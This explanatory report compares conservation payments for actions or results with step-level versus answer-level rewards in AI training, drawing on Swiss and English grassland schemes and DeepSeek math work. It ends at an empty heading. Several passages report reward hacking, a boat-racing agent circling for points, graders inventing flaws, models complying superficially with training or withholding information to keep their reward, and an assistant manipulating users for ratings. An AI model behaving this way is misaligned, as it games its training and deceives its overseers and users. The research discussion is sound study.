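# Paying for Actions or Paying for Outcomes: Conservation Contracts and the Design of Rewards for Learning Agents

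## Paying for actions, paying for results, and rewarding a model in training

Payments for environmental services are contracts under which a government, charity or company pays land managers to look after something that markets seldom reward, such as wildflowers or standing forest. Wunder, Engel and Pagiola (2008) define them as voluntary transactions, conditional on delivery, that pay for either an environmental service or a land use likely to secure it. The European Union spends about 4 billion euros a year on such schemes for farmland and the United States about 6 billion, according to *Comparing effectiveness and return on investment of action- and results-based agri-environmental payments* (Wuepper and Huber, 2022).

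Each conservation contract has to specify what triggers payment. Most farm schemes pay for a practice regardless of the environmental outcome, while a smaller group pays for an outcome and lets the farmer choose the practice. Developers who train AI models by reward face a similar choice between scoring the steps a model takes and scoring only the final result. The analogy between the two is this report's own. The conservation researchers studied farmers and forest owners, so their findings should be assessed as evidence about those groups before anyone applies them to model training.

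### One meadow, two contracts

Under an action-based payment, a landholder earns money for carrying out a prescribed practice, regardless of the result. Switzerland began paying for farmland biodiversity this way in 1999. A farmer who enrolled a hay meadow for low-intensity use agreed to spread no fertiliser and not to cut the grass before 15 June. Late cutting gives wildflowers time to set seed, but the farmer is paid even if no wildflowers grow.

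A results-based payment rewards a measured environmental result, however the landholder achieved it. The Swiss version dates from 2003. The farmer asks for a botanical assessment, and before the first cut an expert searches the field, by a fixed protocol, for plants on a regional list. These are indicator plants, whose presence suggests that the whole meadow is rich in species. A field needs six of them to qualify. As Wuepper and Huber point out, a field with only five gets no results-based payment. Payment also doesn't increase between seven plants and ten.

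Switzerland pays for results on top of what it pays for actions on the same plot, so a farmer who receives both has a hybrid payment. The OECD's *Making Agri-Environmental Payments More Cost Effective* uses the same arrangement to illustrate a hybrid policy, with a base payment for practices and a bonus for results.

From 2016 to 2018, England piloted results payments without a guaranteed base payment. The designers left it out to test how farmers felt about the risk of getting nothing, according to Natural England's *Piloting results-based payments for agri-environment schemes in England* (2019). The assessor stopped at ten places on a diagonal across the meadow, added points for wanted species and subtracted points for unwanted ones. Chaplin (2017), in *Developing Result-based Approaches*, listed five payment tiers, from £112 a hectare for 40 points to £371 for 200 or more. The conventional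 scheme for the same kind of grassland had seven mandatory prescriptions and thirteen optional ones, and farmers had to keep invoices, photographs and livestock records to prove compliance. England still pays for actions. Its Sustainable Farming Incentive for 2026 offers £187 a hectare each year for late hay, which requires at least nine weeks without grazing or cutting and a harvest usually no earlier than mid-July, according to the government page *GRH8*.

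Whether it is better to pay for actions or for results depends on what the regulator can observe. *Should we pay for ecosystem service outputs, inputs or both?* (White and Hanley, 2016) models a regulator who buys conservation from farms with different costs. If the regulator can see those costs, a contract on inputs (land and effort) and a contract on outputs produce the same conservation from the same mix of land and effort. The results differ when the farmer knows things that the regulator does not. A low-cost farm can then pose as a high-cost one and collect more than it needs, and input contracts limit that surplus more cheaply. Where effort is hard to observe, a contract that mixes inputs and outputs does well, because the regulator can tie payment to whatever is hard to fake.

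### Trees left standing

Forest contracts are harder to classify as paying for actions or for results. White and Hanley note that a contract can pay for inputs, for the state of the ecosystem, or for the service the ecosystem provides, and many forest contracts pay for the state. The owner's action is not cutting trees, but the payer checks tree cover in satellite images. Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra (2024), in *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness*, ran contracts like this in Chiapas, Mexico. Owners who chose to sign received 1,000 pesos (about US$50) per enrolled hectare after a year if satellite images, with a ground visit where necessary, showed that the enrolled forest was intact. They lost the whole payment for any detected breach.

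A payment for leaving trees standing could be classed as paying for an action or for a result. The European Commission's *Assessment of result-based interventions* (2024) doesn't count payments for the immediate output of an action as result-based. Its example is a hedgerow, whose presence follows directly from planting or maintaining it, and standing trees seem similar in this respect. The OECD has a separate class for payments based on proxies, and tree cover is a proxy if the buyer cares about carbon or wildlife. Wunder and colleagues' definition includes "land-use likely to secure that service", so it covers forest contracts, but it doesn't settle whether they pay for actions or results. Evidence from these contracts therefore bears on paying for a verified state of the land, which is narrower than paying for the animals that live there.

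### What a reward does to a model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The rule that gives those probabilities is its policy, which depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the trainer gives the model a prompt and samples several outputs. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives each output a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then changes the policy by adjusting the parameters so that outputs with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards become less probable.

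Say the model produces four answers to a question and one is right. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25. The right answer stands 0.75 above it and each wrong answer 0.25 below, and the algorithm pushes on each in proportion. The basic expression, the policy gradient, is:

∇J(θ) = E[ (R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x; θ) ]

Here θ is the policy's parameters and J(θ) is its average reward. The left side is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that average. On the right, π(y | x; θ) is the probability of output y given prompt x, and its gradient term is the direction that makes y more likely. R(x, y) is the reward, and b is a baseline, commonly the average reward across the samples. E is an average over outputs drawn from the current policy. Each sampled output moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more likely if its reward is above the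 baseline, or less likely if its reward is below, by an amount that depends on the difference.

If every sample gets the same reward, no reward differs from the average, so the policy doesn't change. The reward can't directly reinforce an output the model never produces, however well it would have scored, because the algorithm learns only from samples.

When a program can't check the answer to a task, developers often train the grader on human choices between answers. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If one answer's reward is one point higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 73 per cent.

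Designers must also decide whether to grade a model's final answer or its steps. For example, a model might be asked how many pencils each child gets if a teacher buys 5 packs of 12, keeps 18 and shares the rest equally among 6 children. A correct solution has three steps: 5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 18 = 42 and 42 ÷ 6 = 7. Outcome reward is feedback on the final result only, so the model receives a reward of 1 for answering 7 and 0 for any other answer. Process supervision is feedback on the individual steps, so the grader marks each of the three.

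Suppose the model gets the first two lines right and then writes 42 ÷ 6 = 8. The outcome reward is zero, and if other samples did better, the update makes the two correct lines less likely as well as the wrong one. Now suppose it writes 5 × 12 = 62, then 62 − 18 = 42, then 42 ÷ 6 = 7. The two errors cancel, so the answer is right and outcome reward makes both errors more likely. Step labels would catch them, but they require judging every line.

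Process supervision roughly corresponds to action-based payment, and outcome reward to results-based payment. The first match is inexact because a mowing date is fixed in advance for every field, whereas a grader labels a step after the model has written it. The grader accepts any sound step, whether or not the model multiplies first. In that respect a labelled step is more like a small result. A reward for following a set procedure, such as running the tests before submitting code, would be a closer match for the mowing date.

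### What can go wrong with either kind of payment

A farmer who already waited until July to mow can collect the mowing payment without changing anything. Economists call that money a windfall, and they use "additionality" for the part of a result that would not have occurred without the payment. In training, the counterpart is the part of a model's test score gain that would not have occurred without this particular reward.

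The same farmer might spare one meadow and cut the next one earlier to make up the lost hay. This movement of unwanted behaviour to a place the contract does not cover is called leakage, though the European Commission calls it displacement. Similarly, if training penalises what a model writes in one place, the same conduct may continue where it is not graded.

Measurement noise is error in the measured result that does not depend on what the agent did. In the English pilot, farmers scored their own meadows and an adviser scored them again, and the two scores fell in the same payment tier in 66 per cent of assessments. Farmers misidentified some plants. They also strayed from the fixed line across the field, sometimes on purpose, according to Natural England. Deliberate straying does not count as noise. A grading program that sometimes marks a correct answer wrong, for reasons unrelated to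 the answer, adds the same kind of error to training.

Noise and bad weather become financial risks when someone's income depends on the result. Natural England concluded that extreme weather could unfairly expose farmers in the pilot to losses beyond their control. A risk-averse farmer wants extra pay, called a risk premium, to accept an uncertain payment over a sure one. The European Commission cites work by Gars and colleagues in which farmers preferred a hybrid scheme only when results determined just 10 per cent of the payment. A model has no income to protect, so the nearest counterpart to this risk is random variation in the reward, which makes the updates erratic and adds to the computing time the developer needs.

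### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Nobody writes such contracts, and economists and lawyers have spent decades on the incomplete ones that people do write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that a reward function, the rule that assigns rewards in training, has gaps for much the same reasons. One of their cases is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system with the points it scored. The system circled around the targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. Their comparison runs as follows:

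| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions miss their aim |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot foresee every contingency | The designer cannot either, and harmful side effects follow |
| Working out and drafting terms is costly | Engineering a reward is costly |
| Nobody could describe or verify the term for a court | No known technique can train on the quantity |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
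| The parties expect a third party to fill the gap | The designer expects the same |
| One side gains by silence or vagueness | The designer withholds information from the system on purpose, or an advanced system acts to preserve its reward |

The last row is the loosest comparison, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that machines do not bargain over their rewards. The other rows support their main claim, that misspecified rewards are routine and seldom just mistakes, so designers should plan for them. They also take from economics a warning against tying large rewards to whatever is easy to measure. A school that ties a teacher's salary to test scores may get more test practice and less of the teaching that tests don't capture, so a weaker incentive can be better. The English pilot had a small case of this distortion, a mismatch between what raises the measure and what the payer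 values. It scored plots of winter bird food on seed-bearing plants, and some farmers grew stands so tall and dense that birds may have had trouble feeding in them.

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's best-known example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and learns the task with nothing in its way. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function has no term for vases. A woman hired on the same terms walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she could lose money, her job or her reputation. Law and custom impose these penalties even though her contract doesn't mention vases. They conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need some way for machines to draw on law and custom too.

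The robot in the example starts with only its reward, whereas a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Stanczak and colleagues observe that such models absorb many signals about norms from this writing, so a present-day model might well avoid the vase at first. Its later behaviour depends on the reward. If the quickest runs all break the vase and the grader counts only boxes per minute, the update favours those runs, and the model gradually stops avoiding the vase.

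### An offer and an update

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human agents have their own preferences over outcomes, so a principal has to give them an incentive to serve the principal's preferences, whereas the designer of an AI system sets its goal. They argue that this difference is smaller than it looks, because a system trained on an imperfect reward will pursue the stated reward at the designer's expense, which puts the two in conflict.

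For the conservation evidence the difference goes deeper, because so much of that evidence concerns who signs up. In White and Hanley's model every contract has to meet a participation constraint:

payment − cost of effort − cost of land ≥ 0

If the payment does not cover what the farmer gives up, the farmer stays out. Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues tried to recruit 96 forest owners for their trial, and 19 declined, for reasons that included other plans for the land and reluctance to have anyone measure it. Farmers are not always completely free to refuse. Swiss farmers must put at least 7 per cent of their land into the action-based scheme or risk losing other subsidies, so nearly all of them enrol some land, though they still read the terms first and decide which fields to include.

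The policy-gradient expression has no such constraint. It contains no term for the model's costs and no outside option, and the model never weighs up an offer. The algorithm scores some outputs and changes the parameters. Money gives a farmer a reason to act differently this year, and if the payment ended, the farmer could mow in May. A reward changes the parameters that produce all the model's later outputs, and the change remains after the rewards stop, until further training undoes it. Windfalls differ for the same reason. A farmer keeps the money and the conservation budget shrinks, whereas a reward for something the model already does every time uses some computing and leaves the policy unchanged.

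Stanczak and colleagues see more of a contract here. They describe the model as an agent that "implicitly either accepts or rejects" the terms, and they count a failure to converge on the desired output as a rejection. This is convenient for applying contract theory, but it is a poor account of refusal. Training can fail without the model deciding anything, as when the updates are too large or the right output never appears among the samples.

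A model that behaves differently in training than outside it would be a stronger example of something like refusal. Stanczak and colleagues mention systems that comply superficially with the training objective without adopting the intended goals, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider advanced systems that withhold information to keep their first reward. The training algorithm works only on samples, so a model able to control its samples could influence how training changes it. But it would be resisting from inside a process it never agreed to enter, which is still quite different from a landholder declining to sign a contract.

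Payments can change people too. The grassland farmers in the English pilot each took up about four new practices, and participants learned to survey their own plots. But they did the learning themselves, and one of the grassland farmers left after the first year.

AI systems do resemble landholders in one setting, paid work. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models an AI agent that takes on a task for a share of the value of its output and pays for its own computing. The agent picks a cheap or a capable language model and decides how many tokens (small units of text) to use. Accuracy rises with tokens and then levels off, following M(1 − e^(−kx)), where x is the number of tokens, M the highest accuracy the language model can reach and k the speed of the rise. If each token costs c, on a scale where the task's value is one, the agent uses no tokens until its share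 exceeds c/(Mk), the cost of a token divided by the accuracy the first one adds. Reasoning models use some tokens before their accuracy rises above zero, so the agent needs a still higher share to break even with them. The contract affects which language model the agent uses and for how long, but doesn't change either model. Lessons about enrolment and minimum payment apply far more readily to that kind of market than to training.

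## Swiss grassland payments: actions and results compared directly

Switzerland pays for actions and for results on the same farms, so researchers can compare the two within one programme. It still runs both, along with a bonus for linking conservation areas together, according to the farm research journal Agrarforschung Schweiz (2026). By 2013 the programme had fallen short of its targets. Field studies had found benefits for birds and plants, Wuepper and Huber report, but farmers had enrolled less land than the government wanted, and its botanical quality was also too low. A reform that passed in June 2013 put in another 140 million francs, an increase of 60 per cent, and the new rates applied from the following January. (A franc is worth roughly a dollar or a euro.)

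The rates rose unevenly. The results payment for indicator plants went up by 500 francs a hectare in the valleys, the hills and two of the four mountain zones, and by 300 francs in the other two. The action payment for wildflower verges on cropland went up by 1,000 francs everywhere. Some payments didn't rise in some zones. A farmer's gain therefore depended on where the farm was and what the farmer already did there. The new rates also applied to land already in the programme, so a farmer could earn more without changing anything.

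### How the comparison works

Wuepper and Huber used the Swiss farm census for 2010 to 2017, which records each farm's conservation areas, payments, size, livestock and labour every year. They sorted the farms into three treated groups, where payment rates rose for actions only, for results only, or for both, and a control group, 14 per cent of farms, where neither rate rose. The published sizes of the treated groups don't quite agree. One passage puts 6 per cent of farms in the results-only group, which would be about 2,900, but the main results list 4,789.

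Difference-in-differences uses the control group to remove changes after 2013 that had nothing to do with payments. A simple before-and-after comparison would include those changes in the reform's estimated effect. Suppose farms with a higher rate added 0.7 hectares of late-cut grassland each, and control farms added 0.3 hectares each over the same years. The estimated effect of the higher rate is the difference, 0.4 hectares per farm.

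This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform, an assumption called parallel trends. That was doubtful here because some groups were already changing differently before 2014. Wuepper and Huber therefore compared farms of similar size, type and location that received similar subsidies, and their main estimates also allow each group its own earlier trend. Allowing for these trends mattered most where both rates rose, cutting the estimated gain in extensive grassland (mown once a year, after flowering, and never fertilised) from 0.91 hectares a farm to 0.56. The short notice also helped, since farmers had about six months between the vote and the new rates and little chance to adjust in advance.

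Comparing the two schemes with each other also requires assuming that the treated groups would respond alike to the same change in price. This is hard to check because the results-only and action-only groups contain different farms, often in different places and doing different things.

### What the higher rates bought

Where only action rates rose, the average increase was 342 francs a hectare on an old rate of 1,055, and farmers enrolled 0.48 hectares more per farm than they otherwise would have. Where only results rates rose, the increase was 441 francs on 1,005, and the area of species-rich grassland grew by 0.40 hectares. In proportion, a 1 per cent rise in payment brought 0.6 per cent more area under the action scheme and 1.0 per cent more under the results scheme. The uncertainty ranges overlap (0.4 to 0.9 and 0.8 to 1.2), and Wuepper and Huber found no significant difference. Their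 main figures, as averages, are these:

| | Only action rates rose | Only results rates rose | Both rose: action scheme | Both rose: results scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rate (francs per hectare) | 342 | 441 | 189 | 332 |
| Area expected without the rise (hectares per farm) | 2.39 | 0.91 | 3.74 | 1.40 |
| Extra area (hectares per farm) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Windfall (francs per farm) | 819 | 400 | 708 | 464 |
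| Total rise in payment (francs per farm) | 1,113 | 613 | 1,210 | 1,086 |
| Estimated public benefit (francs per farm) | 1,124 | 2,232 | 1,358 | 3,460 |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

Wuepper and Huber also estimate the cost of each additional hectare at 713 francs under the action scheme and 1,102 under the results scheme, again without a significant difference. The range they print for the second figure, 1,475 to 2,321, is probably an error because it doesn't contain 1,102. Recalculating it from the range for additional area gives roughly 920 to 1,470, which still overlaps with the action scheme's range of 504 to 1,193.

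These prices understate what the government must spend, although the paper describes them as that spending. Each is the rise in the rate divided by the extra hectares per farm (342 ÷ 0.48 and 441 ÷ 0.40), which gives the increase in the rate that would draw one more hectare out of an average farm. The government pays the increase on every enrolled hectare, old or new, and also pays the old rate on the new hectares. Dividing the total rise in payment by the extra area and then adding the old rate gives about 3,400 francs per extra hectare for actions and 2,500 for results, so the results scheme is cheaper by this measure.

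### Paying more for the same meadow

A large part of that bill is windfall. Wuepper and Huber calculate it for each farm as:

windfall = rise in rate per hectare × area the farm would have enrolled anyway

For the action scheme this is 342 × 2.39, or about 819 francs. For the results scheme it is 441 × 0.91, or about 400 francs. (The published inputs are rounded, so the products are off by a franc or two.)

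Most of the extra money in both schemes was windfall, which bought nothing new. Windfall made up 819 of the additional 1,113 francs under the action scheme, or 74 per cent, and 400 of the additional 613 under the results scheme, or 65 per cent. These shares are much closer than the amounts in francs. The results scheme's windfall was about half as large partly because farms had far less species-rich grassland to begin with, and a smaller starting area means a smaller windfall whatever triggers the payment.

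Even these shares may be too low. Wuepper and Huber calculate the total rise in payment by multiplying the rise in the rate by the area farmers enrolled. Multiplying their published averages gives about 980 francs for actions and 580 for results, somewhat less than the totals they report, perhaps because rates and areas varied together across farms. Windfall would account for 83 per cent of the lower total for actions and 69 per cent of the lower total for results.

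Part of the action scheme's windfall probably comes from the compulsory 7 per cent of each farm's land, which is about 1.5 hectares on an average Swiss farm of 21 hectares. A higher rate can hardly persuade a farmer to enrol land that the rules already require. The calculation also covers only the increase over the old rates, so it can't show how many farmers would mow late if Switzerland paid them nothing.

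Paying for results can still produce windfalls, because a meadow that already has six indicator species qualifies without any improvement. Canessa, Venus and colleagues (2023), in *Incentives, Rewards or Both in Payments for Ecosystem Services*, asked German farmers to choose between hypothetical grassland contracts and also measured the ecological condition of their farms. Farmers whose land was already rich in species were more likely to accept a results-based contract. They run the least risk of missing the payment, but paying them may also change the least.

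Wuepper and Huber suggest auctions as a remedy. Farmers would name the payment they would accept for conserving more land, and the government would take the best offers instead of raising everyone's rate at once. The OECD points to another option, which is to keep paying for actions but direct the money to the regions where the environmental benefit is greatest. It cites modelling in which this greatly increased the benefit from a given budget. Better-targeted action payments may therefore provide some of the advantage that economists expect from results payments.

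### The value of a species-rich hectare

Wuepper and Huber estimate that each extra franc spent in the results scheme produced 3.6 francs of public benefit, compared with 1.0 in the action scheme. They calculated the benefit by multiplying the extra area by a value per hectare, which was 5,580 francs if the land was species-rich and 2,342 francs if it was only under extensive management.

Those values come from an earlier analysis of 79 European studies in which people stated how much they would pay for the benefits of grassland, not from observations in the field. People offered about 18 euros a year more when a survey described less intensive farming as conserving biodiversity than when it described the same change as maintaining the landscape. Wuepper and Huber applied the biodiversity figure to the results scheme and the landscape figure to the action scheme. They then scaled the amounts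 up to the Swiss population and divided by the area already in each scheme, about 74,000 hectares for results and 112,000 for actions. Because the results scheme covers less land, this division alone makes its estimated value per hectare about 50% higher.

The gap in returns shrinks considerably under other reasonable assumptions. If both kinds of hectare are worth 2,342 francs, the ratio for the results scheme falls from 3.6 to about 1.5. This is still higher than the action scheme's 1.0 because the results scheme lost less money to windfall for each hectare gained.

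A more realistic correction accounts for the fact that Switzerland pays for results on top of actions. A meadow that gains its sixth indicator species was probably already in the action scheme, so the public was already receiving the benefits valued at 2,342 francs. The improvement is worth the difference, 3,238 francs, and the ratio is about 2.1. Adding the old rate that the government pays on new hectares lowers the ratio further, to about 1.3, and lowers the action scheme's ratio to about 0.7.

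Results payments still do better in each of these calculations, but by much less than in the published ratios. The true benefits of both schemes could be higher, since Wuepper and Huber deliberately used the survey method that gave lower values. They also warn that counting the wrong population could matter more than getting the value per person wrong.

They recommend giving priority to results payments where the budget allows. The Swiss evidence supports the narrower claim that a bonus for results can be worth adding to a guaranteed payment for actions. It can't show what would happen if the guaranteed payment were removed, because farmers in the results scheme also received the action payment on the same land.

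### Were there more flowers?

The census records enrolled area, which is only a proxy for wildlife, as Wuepper and Huber acknowledge. The species-rich category is closer to the aim because an expert has to find the plants, but the expert comes only if the farmer asks. A farmer whose meadow already had six indicator species in 2012 might not have requested an assessment until the payment rose by 500 francs a hectare. The census would then show more species-rich grassland even though the meadow had the same plants as before.

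Wuepper and Huber wrote that the programme had prevented further losses of biodiversity on farmland. Agrarforschung Schweiz's *Attitudes towards Results-based Biodiversity Promotion in Switzerland* (2025) reports that Swiss biodiversity continues to decline despite the payments. Both could be right, because the second statement covers more than farmland and the decline might have been faster without the payments. But growth in enrolled area clearly can't be used to measure growth in wildlife.

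*The effect of result-based agri-environmental payments on biodiversity* (Schaub, Roth and Bonev, 2025) provides better evidence on the same reform because it uses plant surveys rather than enrolment records. The surveys come from a national monitoring programme that had followed a large number of randomly selected plots for 20 years, so the counts didn't depend on which farmers had asked for an assessment. The study compares plots on either side of the six-species line, before and after the payment rose. Plots that had been just short of the line gained indicator plants, while plots that already met it did not, so at least part of the response to the higher payment was new plants in the field.

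### The sixth species

The payment's design explains where those gains occurred. A farmer with five indicator species needs only one more to earn the full payment, while a farmer with none needs all six. A farmer with eight could lose two without losing any income. The incentive is therefore strong for the small number of meadows near the six-species threshold and weak for the rest. Agrarforschung Schweiz's *Result-based Agri-environmental Payments*, a summary of the plant-survey study, adds that the higher rate had less effect on plots far below six species, where improvement would cost more.

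An outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else has a similar threshold. If the model's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, it learns nothing from them, even if some of the wrong ones failed only in the last line. It learns from problems it solves some of the time, much as the Swiss gains came from meadows that almost qualified. But a farmer with five species can count them, work out which plant is missing and manage the field to encourage it before receiving any money. The training algorithm can't use a near miss this way unless the grader scores it differently from other wrong answers.

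More thresholds would spread the incentive over more meadows. England's pilot had five payment tiers. In Lower Saxony, in northern Germany, the state's application form for grassland payments (SLA Niedersachsen, *Anlage GL 5*, 2022) has separate options for six and eight indicator species. In *Biodiversity and the design of result-based payments*, Schaub, Pfaff and Bonev (2025) evaluated a Lower Saxony pilot that added higher plant thresholds to the existing one. They used more than 6.7 million bird records that volunteers submitted over 16 years, and a difference-in-differences method for schemes that start at different times in different places. Bird diversity was higher under the pilot than it would have been with the single threshold.

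Birds are a useful check because the contract paid for plants. A farmer might raise the plant count by encouraging the listed species while doing little for other wildlife that depends on the meadow. The greater variety of birds suggests that the benefit extended beyond the listed plants. This evidence is limited because volunteers choose where to look for birds, and if the higher tiers paid more, the extra money may account for some of the gain. The pilot also left the lowest threshold unchanged, so a farmer with only one or two indicator plants was no closer to a first payment.

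## Mathematical reasoning: rewarding correct steps or correct answers

The bird records from Lower Saxony were a test of whether paying for plants had improved anything else. Developers can run a similar test on AI models in mathematics by rewarding correct answers and then having people check whether the reasoning behind them is also sound. Researchers have made this comparison since 2022. The results depend heavily on who or what does the grading, and on whether the grades are used to train the model or only to choose among its answers.

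### School word problems in 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They measured two error rates: the share of all problems with a wrong final answer and, among problems with a correct final answer, the share where human readers found at least one wrong step.

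One of their problems is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model rewarded for correct answers reached the right answer, 12, through nonsensical reasoning. It worked out six masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained two models. The first received only five worked solutions, as examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. The second learned to imitate full solutions written by people. The two models got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5 and 22.3 per cent, but 19.8 per cent of the first model's correct answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4 per cent of the second's.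 Supplying an answer took only one to four tokens per problem, while a written solution took hundreds.

Uesato and colleagues class imitation as process-based, although a model that learns by copying someone else's steps isn't graded on its own. They tested process supervision more directly by training two graders. One learned from final answers alone to predict, after each step, whether the solution would reach the correct answer. The other learned from people, who marked the first serious mistake in 1,560 model-generated solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers then used each grader to train the imitation model further.

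| Training | How the final answer was chosen | Wrong answers (%) | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | Most common of 96 | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of written solutions | Most common of 96 | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reward for correct answers | Answer-trained grader | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation | Answer-trained grader | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | Step-trained grader | 14.1 | 3.5 |
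| Imitation, then reward from answer-trained grader | Answer-trained grader | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then reward from step-trained grader | Step-trained grader | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The last two rows are nearly equal. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason in what the answer-trained grader had learned. Its outputs matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the answer labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that spotting a bad step is easier for a grader than working out the answer. The step-trained grader also started as a copy of the answer-trained one, because there were too few step labels to train it from scratch, and this may have made the two more alike.

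The reasoning figures are rough because the two people who read each solution often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent is the midpoint between 7.9 per cent, where both readers found a mistake, and 31.7 per cent, where at least one did. The imitation model's range is 4.8 to 18.0 per cent, so the two ranges overlap.

Mathematics also suits answer rewards, as Uesato and colleagues point out, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

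### Choosing an answer and training a model

A grader can pick the best of a model's finished solutions, which leaves the model unchanged, or supply the reward in training, which changes the model. Most of the improvement in the 2022 experiments came from picking. When the answer-trained grader chose among 96 solutions, the imitation model's wrong answers fell from 22.3 to 14.8 per cent. Adding training against that kind of grader lowered them only to 12.7 per cent. Similarly, a buyer who inspects 96 meadows and pays for the richest gets a good meadow without improving any of them.

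The best-known evidence for step labels comes from Lightman and colleagues, who in 2023 collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps in model solutions to MATH, a harder set of problems. They compared a grader trained on step labels with one trained on final answers by having each choose among finished solutions. The step-trained grader did significantly better, choosing correct solutions for 78 per cent of a representative sample of the test problems. They also found that step labels were more effective when they chose carefully which solutions to label. They did not use either grader to train the model that wrote the solutions.

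Training is a harder test for a grader than picking among finished solutions, which come from a fixed model. In training, any mistake the grader tends to overrate earns reward and becomes more common, so the grader has to score more and more of the cases it judges badly. *VeriGate* (2026) argues against relying on learned step graders as the main reward because a model can gain reward from their quirks without reasoning any better.

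### Why DeepSeek checked only the answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided learned graders when it trained a model called R1-Zero to reason. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code against tests. A second reward of equal weight went to outputs that put the reasoning between the required markers, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

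The model wrote sixteen answers to each question, and the algorithm scored them against each other:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Dividing by it gives extra weight to rare successes. If only one of the sixteen answers is right, its advantage is nearly 4, compared with about 1 for each correct answer when half are right.

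During training, the model's average score on a 2024 American competition exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Voting among several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The result shows that a model can improve this much without step labels, but DeepSeek reports no matching run with step rewards, so it doesn't show that step labels would have done worse.

DeepSeek objected mainly to using trained models as graders, whether they judge steps or answers. It had seen models exploit such graders in large-scale training, and retraining the graders takes a lot of computing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises an account of the same project that adds two problems with grading steps: in general reasoning it is hard to define a single step, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model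 back from finding better ones. Supporters of results-based payments make a similar case for letting farmers choose their own methods.

DeepSeek did use learned graders of human preference to train the later R1 model on requests that no program can check, such as writing tasks. It used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. This fits DeepSeek's explanation that the problem was the learned graders and not the practice of grading reasoning steps.

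Because its reward ignored the reasoning, R1-Zero produced working that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, even though this made performance slightly worse. The reward was then in effect a hybrid, mostly for the result and a little for how the model wrote its reasoning.

### Grading a whole proof

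Checking answers works only when a problem has a final answer, and a problem that asks for a proof may not have one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. DeepSeek therefore returned to a learned grader, this time one that reads the argument.

To train the grader, mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The grader listed each proof's flaws and then scored it, and its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues trained a second grader to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. When they included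 its verdict in the reward, the first grader's scores stayed as accurate as before, and the average quality of its analyses, as judged by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The model that writes the proofs also had to assess its own work. For output in the required format, its reward was:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score and m is the quality of its self-assessment. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof gets 0.24 if the model admits the flaws and explains them well, but 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. The model therefore gets a small reward for admitting failure and a much larger one for finding the flaws and fixing them before it finishes.

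This reward falls between grading steps and grading answers. The grader reads every step but gives the model a single score for the whole proof, so this is an outcome reward in which the outcome is the proof itself.

DeepSeek also retrained its grader, which it had declined to do for R1. As the model improved, it wrote proofs whose errors the old grader missed. Shao and colleagues ran the grader many times on each new proof, used the second grader to confirm the flaws it reported, and trained an improved grader on the results. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

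The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts marked the proofs, so these scores do not depend on the model having learned to satisfy its own grader. The model relied on heavy selection, writing 64 proofs for each problem, analysing each one 64 times, and revising the best for up to sixteen rounds. Without a similar model trained only on answers for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the success came from the reward.

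### When a program checks every line

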